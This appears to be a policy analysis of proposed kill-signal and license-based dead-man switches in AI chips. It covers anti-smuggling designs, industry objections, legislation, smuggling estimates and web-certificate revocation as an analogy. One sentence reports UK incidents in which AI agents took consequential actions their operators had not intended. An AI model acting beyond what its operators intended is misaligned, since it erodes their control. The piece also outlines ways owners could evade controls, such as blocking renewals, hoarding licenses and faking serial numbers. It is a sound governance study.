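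Each request would also be fairly large. A nonce is 16 bytes, so 1,000 blocks produce 16 kilobytes. Petrie estimates a request at about 10 kilobytes and warns that this size may worry operators who keep their data centers off all outside networks. A random number looks just like encrypted data, so an operator can't tell by inspection whether the file leaving the building contains only nonces.

He would use several kinds of block in case an attacker found a flaw in one. Some blocks could replace the random number with a count of the licenses they had used, which would take about 2,000 one-time memory bits for daily licenses over five years. Others could share a secret key with the authorizer in case quantum computers break public-key signatures. A third kind would use no cryptography and instead require a different selection of secret bits each time.

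### When the power goes off

Both designs discard the remaining allowance when the chip loses power. In the firmware design, an owner who shuts down a chip one day into the example license loses the other 5.8 days. To save the unused allowance, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but the owner couldn't, and Petrie doesn't assume that existing chips have such memory. An honest owner can limit the loss by keeping spare licenses in the chip's storage, so the chip can load the next one after a restart without contacting anybody.

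The 2025 design is stricter. Every block starts with an allowance of zero, and a block that relies on random numbers generates a new nonce. A license the owner requested before the shutdown would match the old nonce, so it wouldn't work. After every reboot, the chip can't compute until the authorizer answers a new request, so after a power failure a whole data center would be waiting for licenses at once.

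However, this is also the design's best feature against theft, because a thief has to unplug a chip to carry it away, and the chip then loses its allowance. Under the firmware design, a thief who took a chip with a month of unused licenses in its memory could use it for a month. The difference comes entirely from the nonces. Blocks that counted their licenses instead would be less strict, because the authorizer could predict the next number and sign licenses for several restarts ahead.

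### A chip that already checks licenses

Supporters can point to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that works in a similar way. Customers must buy licenses to unlock certain functions already built into Intel's processors. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as an example of chip licensing in use, and Ansari notes that RAND compared its own scheme to it. Intel's product shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware with functions that stay off until licensed, administer the licenses, and still run a viable business.

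Intel's licensing is much weaker evidence on whether licensing could stop a smuggler. A customer who doesn't buy an Intel license still has a working processor without some extras, but an owner whose AI chip has run out of licenses has lost nearly everything they paid for, so they have a far stronger reason to attack the mechanism. CNAS warns that companies don't typically design the commercial versions of these technologies to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

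Petrie mentions another precedent, the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced for some of its graphics cards in 2021. He thinks licensing would probably be simpler to program than these limits, since a licensed chip needn't detect what kind of calculation it is doing.

### What exists and what is on paper

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could produce a firmware proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. Two years later, Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and put off-switches and on-chip meters in the category "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The H100 already counts its operations and memory transfers, but those counters are meant for finding faults and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that has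 to resist tampering by the chip's owner. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance (2026)*, published three months after Ansari's review, also describes enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals that engineers couldn't yet build.

Petrie's security block is also still a design. He estimated its size by adding up the sizes of circuits others had published, and he reports no test of a complete block.

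In November 2023, according to Wired (2024), the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security showed how the security module of an Intel processor could restrict unauthorized use of an AI model. The demonstration protected a model, but a licensed chip would have to withhold its computing power from every model.

The closest thing to a working dead-man chip is the more recent gate in *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), which lets an AI accelerator run only the jobs that a separate authority has approved. El-Hadedy built it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The accelerator multiplies matrices, and a processor normally starts each multiplication by writing 12 instructions that specify where the data is, how large the matrices are and when to begin. The gate sits between the processor and the accelerator. The authority encrypts the whole list of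 instructions together with a sequence number. The gate holds the list until it has checked every part, then marks the approval as used and passes the instructions to the accelerator.

The gate follows the same rules as Petrie's firmware. It accepts an approval only if its number is higher than the last one, so a skipped approval can never be used later, and it uses up each approval before the work starts. El-Hadedy tested the gate with a small embedded chip running a language model. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that he had altered or repeated. He also proved mathematically that, for every possible input, the circuit releases jobs only as it should. The check added about ten microseconds to each job, or about two milliseconds to each pass through the model, which takes 210 jobs.

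When approvals stop arriving, this accelerator finishes its current job and then stops. The experiment shows that a circuit can enforce single-use authorization on real AI work without slowing it much. But El-Hadedy designed the system to protect an accelerator from faulty or hijacked software. He trusts whoever controls the hardware and does not address physical attacks. A reset erases the record of used approvals and the secret key that the gate shares with the authority, so someone trustworthy has to control the reset. A smuggler who had the chip would control it instead. Approving every multiplication separately would also be impractical for a regulator, who would have to answer 210 requests for one pass of a small model.

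*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents (2026)* proposes a way to divide that labor. People would decide slowly and online how large a budget a model should have, and sign a license for it. The accelerator would deduct each use of the model from that budget, quickly and offline. The proposal also adds a hardware limit that no license can exceed, which Petrie's designs lack. Someone who stole the signing key could still keep writing new licenses, but none of them could last forever.

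Even a finished design would take years to have much effect. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had the mechanism. A manufacturer that started in January 2027 would reach that point between the middle of 2032 and the beginning of 2035. A firmware update would be much faster because it could also reach chips that customers already own. Governments could order owners to install it or make installation a condition of buying more chips, but owners who didn't want more chips could ignore that condition. *The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)* notes that data center chips already in circulation will stay in use for a substantial period, whatever rules apply to new ones, and smugglers would presumably pay more for these existing chips.

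## The case against building either switch into chips

Both designs need a chipmaker willing to build them, and Nvidia, the largest, opposes the idea outright. It gave its reasons in August 2025, a few days after China's internet regulator summoned it over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for Chinese customers to comply with US export rules. The regulator asked whether the H20 contained a back door, a hidden way into a device. It cited calls in the US Congress for tracking exported chips, and American experts who had supposedly said Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 could do either.

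### Nvidia's argument

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips contain such controls and argues that none should. Nvidia's processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. Nvidia says a built-in way to disable them would be "a gift to hackers", who would need to find only that one function. Security engineers prefer defense in depth, layering several safeguards so that no single flaw can bring down the system. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies hurried to fix them. Nvidia regards a mandatory kill switch as a deliberate flaw of the same kind and expects it would make buyers lose trust in American technology.

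The proposals would not affect all of those uses. CNAS wanted security modules only on high-performance data center chips, which would leave out most scanners and radars, though hospitals also rely on models that run in data centers.

Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer that keeps a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. The comparison fits a kill signal well, since anyone who stole the remote could stop the car on a highway. With a dead-man switch, the dealer would instead send the driver a new code every week, and the car would stop if no code arrived. Stealing the machine that makes the codes would only let someone keep cars running, but destroying it would eventually stop them all.

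The single-point-of-failure objection applies to both designs, though an attacker would exploit each one differently. Petrie's thousands of security blocks provide defense in depth inside the chip, but every block would still need licenses from the same authorizer.

Nvidia also objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. Only a kill signal could work without the owner's knowledge, because its receiver can sit unused in a chip for years. The owner of a licensed chip would know about the control from having to keep fetching licenses. Whether that owner consents is less clear, since refusing the terms leaves them with a useless chip.

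Nvidia's claim that single-point controls are "always a bad idea" is hard to reconcile with its own products. An H100 checks its firmware for Nvidia's signature before it starts, so its owner already depends on Nvidia to keep one private key safe. Nvidia could fairly answer that secure boot protects the owner from attackers, while a kill switch protects other people from the owner. But that argument is about whose interests a chip should serve, which engineering can't settle.

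### The Clipper Chip

Nvidia cites the example of the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a way for the police to listen. The National Security Agency designed the chip's encryption method and kept it secret.

For each call, two Clipper phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the speech. Each chip also attached a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted under a second key unique to that chip. The government held a copy of every chip's unique key, split into halves that two agencies stored separately. Police with legal authority could collect both halves, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

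A user could have escaped this by deleting the block, so the receiving chip refused to work unless the block passed a check. The check was only 16 bits long, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts and less than an hour on average. The call would then have strong encryption that the police couldn't undo. Few customers outside government wanted the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

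Nvidia concludes from this history that built-in access creates central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit and destroys users' confidence. The point about confidence fits well. But Blaze's attack let owners evade the government's control while keeping the benefits of the chip; it didn't let strangers listen to anyone's calls. The nearest equivalent in an AI chip is a failure to stop, so the attack is stronger evidence that switches would fail than that hackers would hijack them. The mistake Blaze exploited is also easy to avoid. Forzani's circuit checks a 128-bit tag, which is too long for anyone to guess by trying tags at random.

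The larger difference is that Clipper's stored keys could decrypt private conversations, including ones recorded before anyone obtained the keys. Neither a license check nor a kill signal reads the owner's data or models. Someone who stole the authorizer's key could disrupt or permit computing, but couldn't use the key to read anyone's messages.

CNAS made a similar reply in its 2024 report, arguing that on-chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. But it also proposed hardware that would let an outsider verify how much computing or which data a training run had used. As Castro points out, the authorizer could then refuse renewals to an operator who wouldn't report this information. The license itself would still collect no information, but the operator would have to disclose some to get it. The Clipper comparison therefore has some force against licenses with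 such conditions, but much less against a kill signal or a license without conditions.

### What foreign buyers fear

Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, gives the example of an Indian company that resells 10,000 Nvidia GPUs to a Chinese firm and then gets no more licenses for them. He worries that the US government could shut down honest buyers' computing clusters in the same way.

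Castro cites the Biden administration's own concern that China might remotely disable cars on American roads and cranes in American ports. He thinks US policymakers would be outraged if another country built such controls into products it sold to the United States. He also expects the mechanisms to raise chipmakers' costs and the price of computing without adding anything customers want, while China develops its own chips. He does not estimate the cost. His point about foreign reactions is better supported, since China's regulator questioned Nvidia about remote shutdown the following year, before any law required chips to have it.

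America's allies also fear kill switches in imported technology. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records the chair of Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy telling the House of Commons in June 2026 that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. The Norwegian operator's own tests had found a less deliberate mechanism, a remote connection for software updates and diagnostics that the manufacturer could in theory use to stop a bus. By that standard, any product that accepts its maker's updates has a potential kill switch.

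In the same debate, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah warned about Britain's reliance on American cloud companies. As evidence of the danger, she cited the US government's recent decision to withdraw foreigners' access to Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. That withdrawal did not require a switch in a chip. A country can protect itself from such a cutoff by buying its own chips and running its own models on them, but either switch would weaken that protection.

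Licensing would leave a buyer more exposed than a kill signal would, because a buyer could block a kill signal by keeping its data center off outside networks but could not block a refusal to renew its license. That makes licensing effective against smugglers, but it also makes an honest ally dependent on Washington. An allied government could ask for its own key to sign licenses, but it could then also license chips that Washington wanted to stop.

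Supporters of chip security answer that the present system also costs American companies foreign sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that when officials can't tell where chips go, they must either block sales to whole regions or accept smuggling. It cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. On this view, officials could allow sales to more countries if chips stayed under control. This is plausible, but it supports knowing where chips are, which doesn't require a way to disable them.

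### Britain says no

The British government has rejected even a power to order shutdowns. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel 2026), proposed in June 2026, would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them, during an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Data center operators would have had to install the equipment needed to comply, keep a secure channel open for orders and hold regular drills. An operator whose systems the government had turned off could have gone to the High Court, which could have awarded compensation. The amendment would have created much of what a kill signal needs outside the chip, though it did not call for a switch in the chip itself.

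Members of the House of Lords also called for emergency powers (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on September 11, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*).

Ministers didn't dispute the danger. Four days earlier, Narayan (2026) had told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several incidents that summer in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators hadn't intended.

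The Cabinet Office's reason is strongest when the dangerous system is abroad. An order to a data center in London wouldn't stop a model running in Virginia, and many British organizations depend on foreign technology. Switches in chips could in principle work across borders, but only for whoever held the keys, and for American chips that would probably be an American authorizer. The reason is weaker for systems running in Britain, the kind Sobel's amendment covered. Pressure for such a power has continued. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed a "power to stop" among ten gaps in AI regulation.

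### Checking location without a switch

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, avoids most of these objections because it would require a way to check a chip's location but would leave the chip running wherever it was found. Representatives Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House.

One way to comply would be the kind of location check that CNAS suggested combining with licenses. A server sends the chip a short message, or ping, and times the reply. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 0.8 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 160 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 80 kilometers (50 miles) away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make a reply from a distant chip arrive early. The chip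 has to sign its reply, or another machine near the server could answer for it.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that Nvidia already sells a function called remote attestation, which uses signed statements from a chip to prove its identity and settings to customers. A location check could therefore be added through a software update. The chip's seller would receive the results and notify the government only if there were credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

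A location check also differs from either switch when a chip doesn't answer. The chip keeps running, but the seller has a reason to ask questions. The check therefore can't stop a chip by mistake, and a smuggled chip can run for as long as it lasts. The authorities can only investigate the buyer and block later sales. For data centers cut off from outside networks, the bill would accept on-site audits or certification by an American company that controls the chips.

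Audits are easier to fool when they are announced in advance. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. The smuggler who set up chips in Malaysia for inspectors to see could easily have prepared for a scheduled visit.

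The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the bill bans kill switches, but the passage it quotes only prevents officials from using the Act to demand one. Under that passage, nobody may read the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch". The passage wouldn't stop a manufacturer from building one or Congress from requiring one later.

Industry groups oppose even the location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The same objection would apply more strongly to both kinds of switch, because every part of them has to work even when the chip's owner is trying to defeat them.

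This argument looks weak against location checks. The Fund reports working prototypes on H100 chips and quotes Nvidia calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes a later MIT Technology Review interview in which Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the bill's measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could show customers which country their chips are in, but it wouldn't tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

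Foster's bill left the House Foreign Affairs Committee without a dissenting vote. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reports that it is now one of three chip measures the Senate may add to the annual defense bill, and quotes a supporter who considers the White House the remaining hurdle. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a set of chip restrictions to the defense bill. Negotiators expect to release the final text this month. Under the March version of Foster's bill, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips, and it could choose audits instead of pings.

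Nvidia has some reason to suspect that stricter controls will follow location checks. Foster told the magazine that he plans a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a license to operate, and the license would be verified before a chip could connect. But if the check happened only when a chip connected, a chip that never connected would escape it, so Foster would still have to decide what such a chip should do.

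## What each design does when communications are cut

A chip that receives no signal can't distinguish a blocked kill command from one that was never sent, or a refused license from a broken connection. A web browser has the same problem when it can't reach the server that reports whether a site's certificate has been revoked.

This ambiguity puts a hard limit on what a dead-man design can do. Suppose two identical chips loaded identical licenses this morning, one in a hospital's data center and one in a smuggler's warehouse. At noon, a digger cuts the hospital's cable, and the authorizer learns about the smuggler and stops issuing licenses for the warehouse chip. Neither chip receives anything after noon, so both behave the same way. If the designer lets the hospital's chip run for d days without contact, the smuggler's chip will also run for up to d days after the authorizer withdraws permission.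 A cleverer circuit wouldn't help, because both chips receive the same inputs.

If a chip's holder can block messages, the chip can't be cut off sooner than the longest outage it is designed to tolerate. The same limit applies to responses milder than a full shutdown. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that a chip that misses its check-in should lose some capability instead of shutting down at once, so that its owner can keep operating. A smuggler's chip would also keep running at that reduced level.

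A kill-signal chip keeps working through a communications outage of any length, and it runs indefinitely if the kill command can't reach it.

### A seven-day license

Suppose each license lasts seven days on a chip running at full speed. The time left when contact ends depends on how often the owner renews the license.

Some owners might load a new seven-day license only when the old one runs out. If the expiry times fall evenly across the week, one-seventh of the chips stop each day after contact ends, so the share still running after t days is 1 − t/7, or 86% after one day. Other owners might renew every chip's license to the full seven days once a day, so each chip would have between six and seven days left when contact ends.

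| Days since contact ended | Licensed chips renewed at expiry | Licensed chips topped up daily | Kill-signal chips that no command reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86% still running | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.5 | 7% | 50% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 365 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

(In practice a few chips would have missed a top-up, so slightly fewer than 100% would last six days.)

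The figures are the same for an accidental outage and a deliberate refusal to renew. Renewing only at expiry works badly in both cases, because an honest owner loses a seventh of its capacity on the first day of an outage, and an authorizer who has withdrawn permission still waits up to a week for the last chip to stop. With a license of L days and a renewal every r days, the owner's chips are guaranteed to keep running through an outage of L − r days, and the authorizer waits at most L days. More frequent renewal therefore protects the owner against longer outages without lengthening the authorizer's longest wait, though it raises the average wait from 3.5 days to 6.5.

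License timing matters more for training than for other work, because a large training run can stall when a few of its chips stop. With staggered licenses, the whole run could stop on the first day of a communications cut, at least until the operator regrouped the remaining chips. The operator would probably prefer to renew all the licenses together.

In Petrie's 2025 design, a license adds a fixed amount to whatever allowance is left, so the authorizer also has to limit how much it issues. An owner who loaded a seven-day license every day would gain six spare days each time and have 180 days of allowance left after 30 days. To keep the balance at seven days, the authorizer should issue a seven-day license at the start and a one-day license each day after that.

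### Chips whose owners hide them

A smuggled chip that no kill signal can reach can run for the rest of its working life. If that is five years, the chip runs about 260 times as long as a seven-day license would allow. A hidden chip with a dead-man switch runs until it uses up its remaining allowance and any licenses the smuggler has saved, provided the authorizer knows to stop issuing more. Petrie points out that smugglers would have to keep submitting false license applications, and each one gives the authorizer another chance to catch them.

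How much this difference matters depends on how many chips end up in such hands. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia used to call smuggling "a drop in the bucket". On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time Huang publicly acknowledged the smuggling. Huang added that Nvidia can't control how its chips move through the supply chain.

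*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate. It puts the computing power that smugglers took into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

Epoch estimated the number in two ways. It added up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and unnoticed cases. It also multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by how much each seemed to sell. The supply-chain method gave 530,000 and the dealer method 700,000, which is fairly good agreement for a secret trade. Epoch's total for 2024, 169,000 chips, is also close to the roughly 140,000 that CNAS (2025) had estimated, but this is weaker evidence because Epoch borrowed part of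 its dealer model from CNAS.

The weakest input is the share of smuggling that anyone detects. Epoch's list of cases comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be about 350,000 if those cases were 80% of it, and about 2.8 million if they were 10%. Epoch considers both rates possible and takes 25% as its central guess, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two cases also make up nearly nine-tenths of the list. One is the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of chips by employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia's auditors could find only about 86,000 in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses,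 and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips were diverted.

Even a successful audit may not prove much. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites an investigation by The Information into smugglers who knew an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and stuck them on other machines. Trade statistics are harder to fake. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

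The evidence is good enough to reject "a drop in the bucket", though the true number of smuggled chips is uncertain by a factor of about five. That number also differs from the number of chips that a command couldn't reach. Some smuggled chips are probably online today, since nobody can yet use a network connection to stop them, and some lawful chips would become unreachable in a crisis. China legally imported H20 chips equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. If those chips had contained an American kill signal, the Chinese government could have told their owners to disconnect them.

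Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which is generally legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. Either design could stop the rented chips much more easily, because they are in data centers outside China whose operators could receive an order. A switch aimed at smuggling has to work on the chips inside China, where a kill signal would be close to useless.

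### Saved licenses

Licensing works better than a kill signal on hidden chips only if the owner hasn't saved up licenses. Suppose the authorizer issues a seven-day license every week, and the owner runs the chip only every other week. After a year the owner has 26 unused licenses. If the authorizer then refuses to issue more, the chip can run for another six months.

One defense is to require proof of use. The chip uses its own private key to sign a statement listing the licenses it has used, and the authorizer issues the next license only after checking the statement. In his 2024 paper, Petrie rates this feature as medium importance, below secure boot and protected memory. That seems too low because his example license has no expiry date, so without proof of use, the cutoff delay is limited only by the number of licenses the authorizer has ever issued.

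The other defense is to tie each license to a fresh nonce, so an owner can't stockpile license files. The owner could still request one license after another and build up a large allowance inside the chip, as in the 180-day example, so the authorizer has to track how much it has granted each chip and when. But that allowance disappears when the chip loses power, so it's much harder to move or sell than a folder of license files.

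Both defenses also hurt honest owners. A hospital that keeps a month of spare licenses for emergencies has the same files as a smuggler hoarding them, so a rule that takes away the smuggler's licenses also takes away the hospital's.

### Renewal across an air gap

Some data centers are air-gapped, meaning they are disconnected from all outside networks, often because they handle classified or sensitive personal data. A kill signal sent over the internet can't reach them, but the authorizer can phone a law-abiding operator and ask them to switch off the chips.

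Licensing can work at these sites, and the simplest version suits them well because data only travels inward once the operator has sent the authorizer a list of its chips. An operator who worries about leaks therefore has little reason to object.

Both defenses against hoarding are incompatible with this arrangement because they require data to leave the building. Proof of use requires a signed report from every chip, and fresh requests require a new set of nonces for every renewal. Petrie estimates 10 kilobytes per chip, so 10,000 chips would send out about 100 megabytes of random-looking data each time. Security blocks that number their licenses in order would avoid this, but the authorizer could then sign licenses months ahead, and the operator could save them.

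An air-gapped operator who lets no data out can hoard authorizations, so the authorizer has to limit the hoard by issuing them in small batches or by sending inspectors to read the chips' reports on site. O'Gara and colleagues list the conflict between air-gapping and location checks, which need a network, as an open research question.

### Cutting off somebody else's chips

So far the chip's owner has been the one blocking messages, to keep the chip running. An enemy of the owner might also block them, to stop the owner's licensed chips. The enemy only has to keep the chips out of contact until their allowance runs out, which doesn't require stealing a key or breaking any cryptography.

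An attacker could block license renewals for every owner at once by flooding the authorizer's servers with traffic or shutting them down. Those servers are a better target than one data center's cables, which would be difficult to keep cut for a week because repair crews would be working on them. If the authorizer licenses only chips that pass a location check, the attacker could instead disable the servers that time the chips' replies, as O'Gara and colleagues warn. They also suggest that regulators could treat an unusually slow reply as suspicious and assume the chip is somewhere it shouldn't be. During such an attack, congestion could slow replies from chips in permitted locations, and a regulator who followed that advice would refuse to license them.

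Chips with a kill signal would keep running if communications were cut. This is a weakness when an attacker wants them to keep running, for instance because it has taken over the model on them. The attacker could then cut the link to block a stop command, and someone on site would have to turn the machines off by hand.

If the network is cut, Petrie would use the days left on the licenses to restore contact by satellite link or by physically carrying nonces and licenses on storage devices. For 10,000 chips with 1,000 security blocks each, the nonces would take up 160 megabytes and the licenses about 640 megabytes, at 64 bytes each for a common type of signature. A slow satellite link of one megabit a second could transmit both in under two hours, and a courier could carry them on a memory card.

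These fallbacks avoid part of the trade-off between cutoff delay and outage tolerance. With several channels, an honest owner is cut off only when all of them fail, so a license needs to last only long enough to get one channel working, even if repairing the main one takes weeks. The extra channels don't help a smuggler, because the authorizer refuses the smuggler's requests on every channel. They help a kill signal much less, because a holder who has shielded the chip from one radio signal has probably shielded it from the others.

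The fallbacks depend on preparation. If a courier needs two days for the round trip, an owner who renews only at expiry will have lost 29% of its chips by the time the licenses arrive, while one who tops up daily will have lost none. The chips also have to stay powered until then, because under the 2025 design a power cut would make the licenses in transit useless. If a storm or an attacker cut both the network and the electricity, the outage tolerance would fall from days to however long the backup generators ran.

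A second channel doesn't help if the authorizer can't sign anything. Petrie considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the signing keys, which would eventually disable all the chips permanently. He recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the keys in different places.

### Counting the chips that don't answer

Which design stops chips sooner on average depends heavily on the share of chips that a command wouldn't reach. Suppose the authorizer wants to stop a group of chips that would otherwise last about another 910 days (two and a half years). A kill signal stops the reachable chips almost immediately, and the others run for all 910 days. If 3% are unreachable, the average chip runs for another 27 days. Seven-day licenses topped up daily would let the average chip run for 6.5 days, assuming nobody had saved any licenses. The averages are equal when about 0.7% of the chips, or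 one in 140, are unreachable.

This average is a reasonable measure for someone worried about the total computing that smugglers obtain, but a poor one for someone trying to halt an attack in progress, who would accept leaving 3% of the chips running to stop the other 97% within the hour. The relevant share is also the one among the chips the authorizer wants to stop, which could be nearly all in a smuggling case and nearly none in a cooperative company's data center.

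Nobody has measured either share. The closest thing to a measurement is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which uses reports from servers and the delay in their replies to judge whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia said on November 30 that it would require the tool at non-U.S. neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), but Megaspeed alone imported more than that.

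To properly count the chips that a message couldn't reach, the seller would need to send a signed request to every chip it had sold and wait about a week for replies. Auditors could then make unannounced visits to a random sample of the silent chips to find out how many were air-gapped, broken or gone. The Chip Security Act could produce such a count if the Commerce Department chose pings, but scheduled audits alone wouldn't show which chips a message could reach. The count would still be a minimum, because owners who answer a harmless ping might disconnect their chips if the next message could stop the chips from working.

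The right length for a license depends on how long lawful data centers lose every communication channel at once, and that figure is missing. Operators could partly measure it with drills, disconnecting the main link without notice and timing how long it takes to renew the license by satellite or courier. If nearly all of them renewed within a day, licenses could be much shorter than a week.

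## What web certificates show about revoking and expiring

No AI chip with either kind of switch has a track record yet, but closely similar mechanisms have been used on the web at a very large scale. When a browser opens a secure website, the site sends it a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a public key. An organization called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. The site then has to prove that it holds the matching private key, so an impostor can't pass as the site with just a copy of the certificate.

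Someone who steals a website's private key can impersonate the site for as long as browsers accept its certificate. The authority that issued the certificate can revoke it early by publishing a signed notice that it is no longer valid. This resembles a kill signal, because a browser that doesn't receive the notice keeps accepting the certificate. An unrevoked certificate lasts until the expiry date written in it. Expiry resembles a dead-man switch, because the site stops working unless the authority issues a new certificate in time.

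### Soft fail and hard fail

Browsers have had two ways to find out about revocations. A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a long list of the serial numbers of certificates an authority has revoked. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser ask about one certificate at a time. The authority replies with a signed statement, typically valid for a few days, that the certificate is good or revoked.

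Browser makers had to decide what to do when a revocation check got no reply, and their choice determines whether the same protocol works like a kill signal or a license. If the browser accepts the certificate anyway (soft fail), only a reply of "revoked" stops the site. If it rejects the certificate (hard fail), the site works only while the browser can get a recent reply of "good", which lasts a few days.

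Browsers almost always failed soft, meaning they accepted a certificate when they couldn't check whether it had been revoked. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome, demonstrated this in *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. He wrote a proxy, a relay between a browser and the internet, that let secure connections through but returned an error for every other request, including revocation checks. Internet Explorer 8 gave no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 only removed the label that marks specially vetted sites, which Langley didn't notice until a reader pointed it out. Chrome showed a small warning that he expected most people to ignore.

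An attacker who has stolen a key must intercept the victim's traffic to use it, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot or controlling a country's cables. An attacker who can do that can usually block the revocation check too. Langley's ImperialViolet post *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares soft fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because the browser accepts the certificate when the check gets no answer.

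An attacker who is close to a website's servers or has hijacked the site's name may be unable to block the revocation check, but ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) describes two ways around it. The attacker can save a "good" reply from before the revocation and attach it to the connection until that reply expires. An attacker who controls the site can also pass an authority's ownership test and get a new certificate, then move to another authority when the first one revokes it.

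GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* disputes that soft fail is useless, arguing that many attackers aren't in a position to block the check. Langley himself conceded one such case, since someone who emails a victim a malicious program with a stolen signature often can't also interfere with the victim's network.

Both sides of this dispute apply to AI chips, because a smuggler is always well placed to block a kill signal, but a criminal who rents chips in someone else's data center usually isn't.

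### Why browsers didn't insist on an answer

Hard fail would have closed the hole, but Langley gave several reasons against it in 2014. Connections to OCSP servers sometimes fail for no particular reason, so users would see more errors. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often require guests to log in on a secure page but block everything else, including the server that could confirm the page's certificate hasn't been revoked. Anyone who took an authority's OCSP service offline would also take down every site that depended on it, which would make those servers a much more attractive target.

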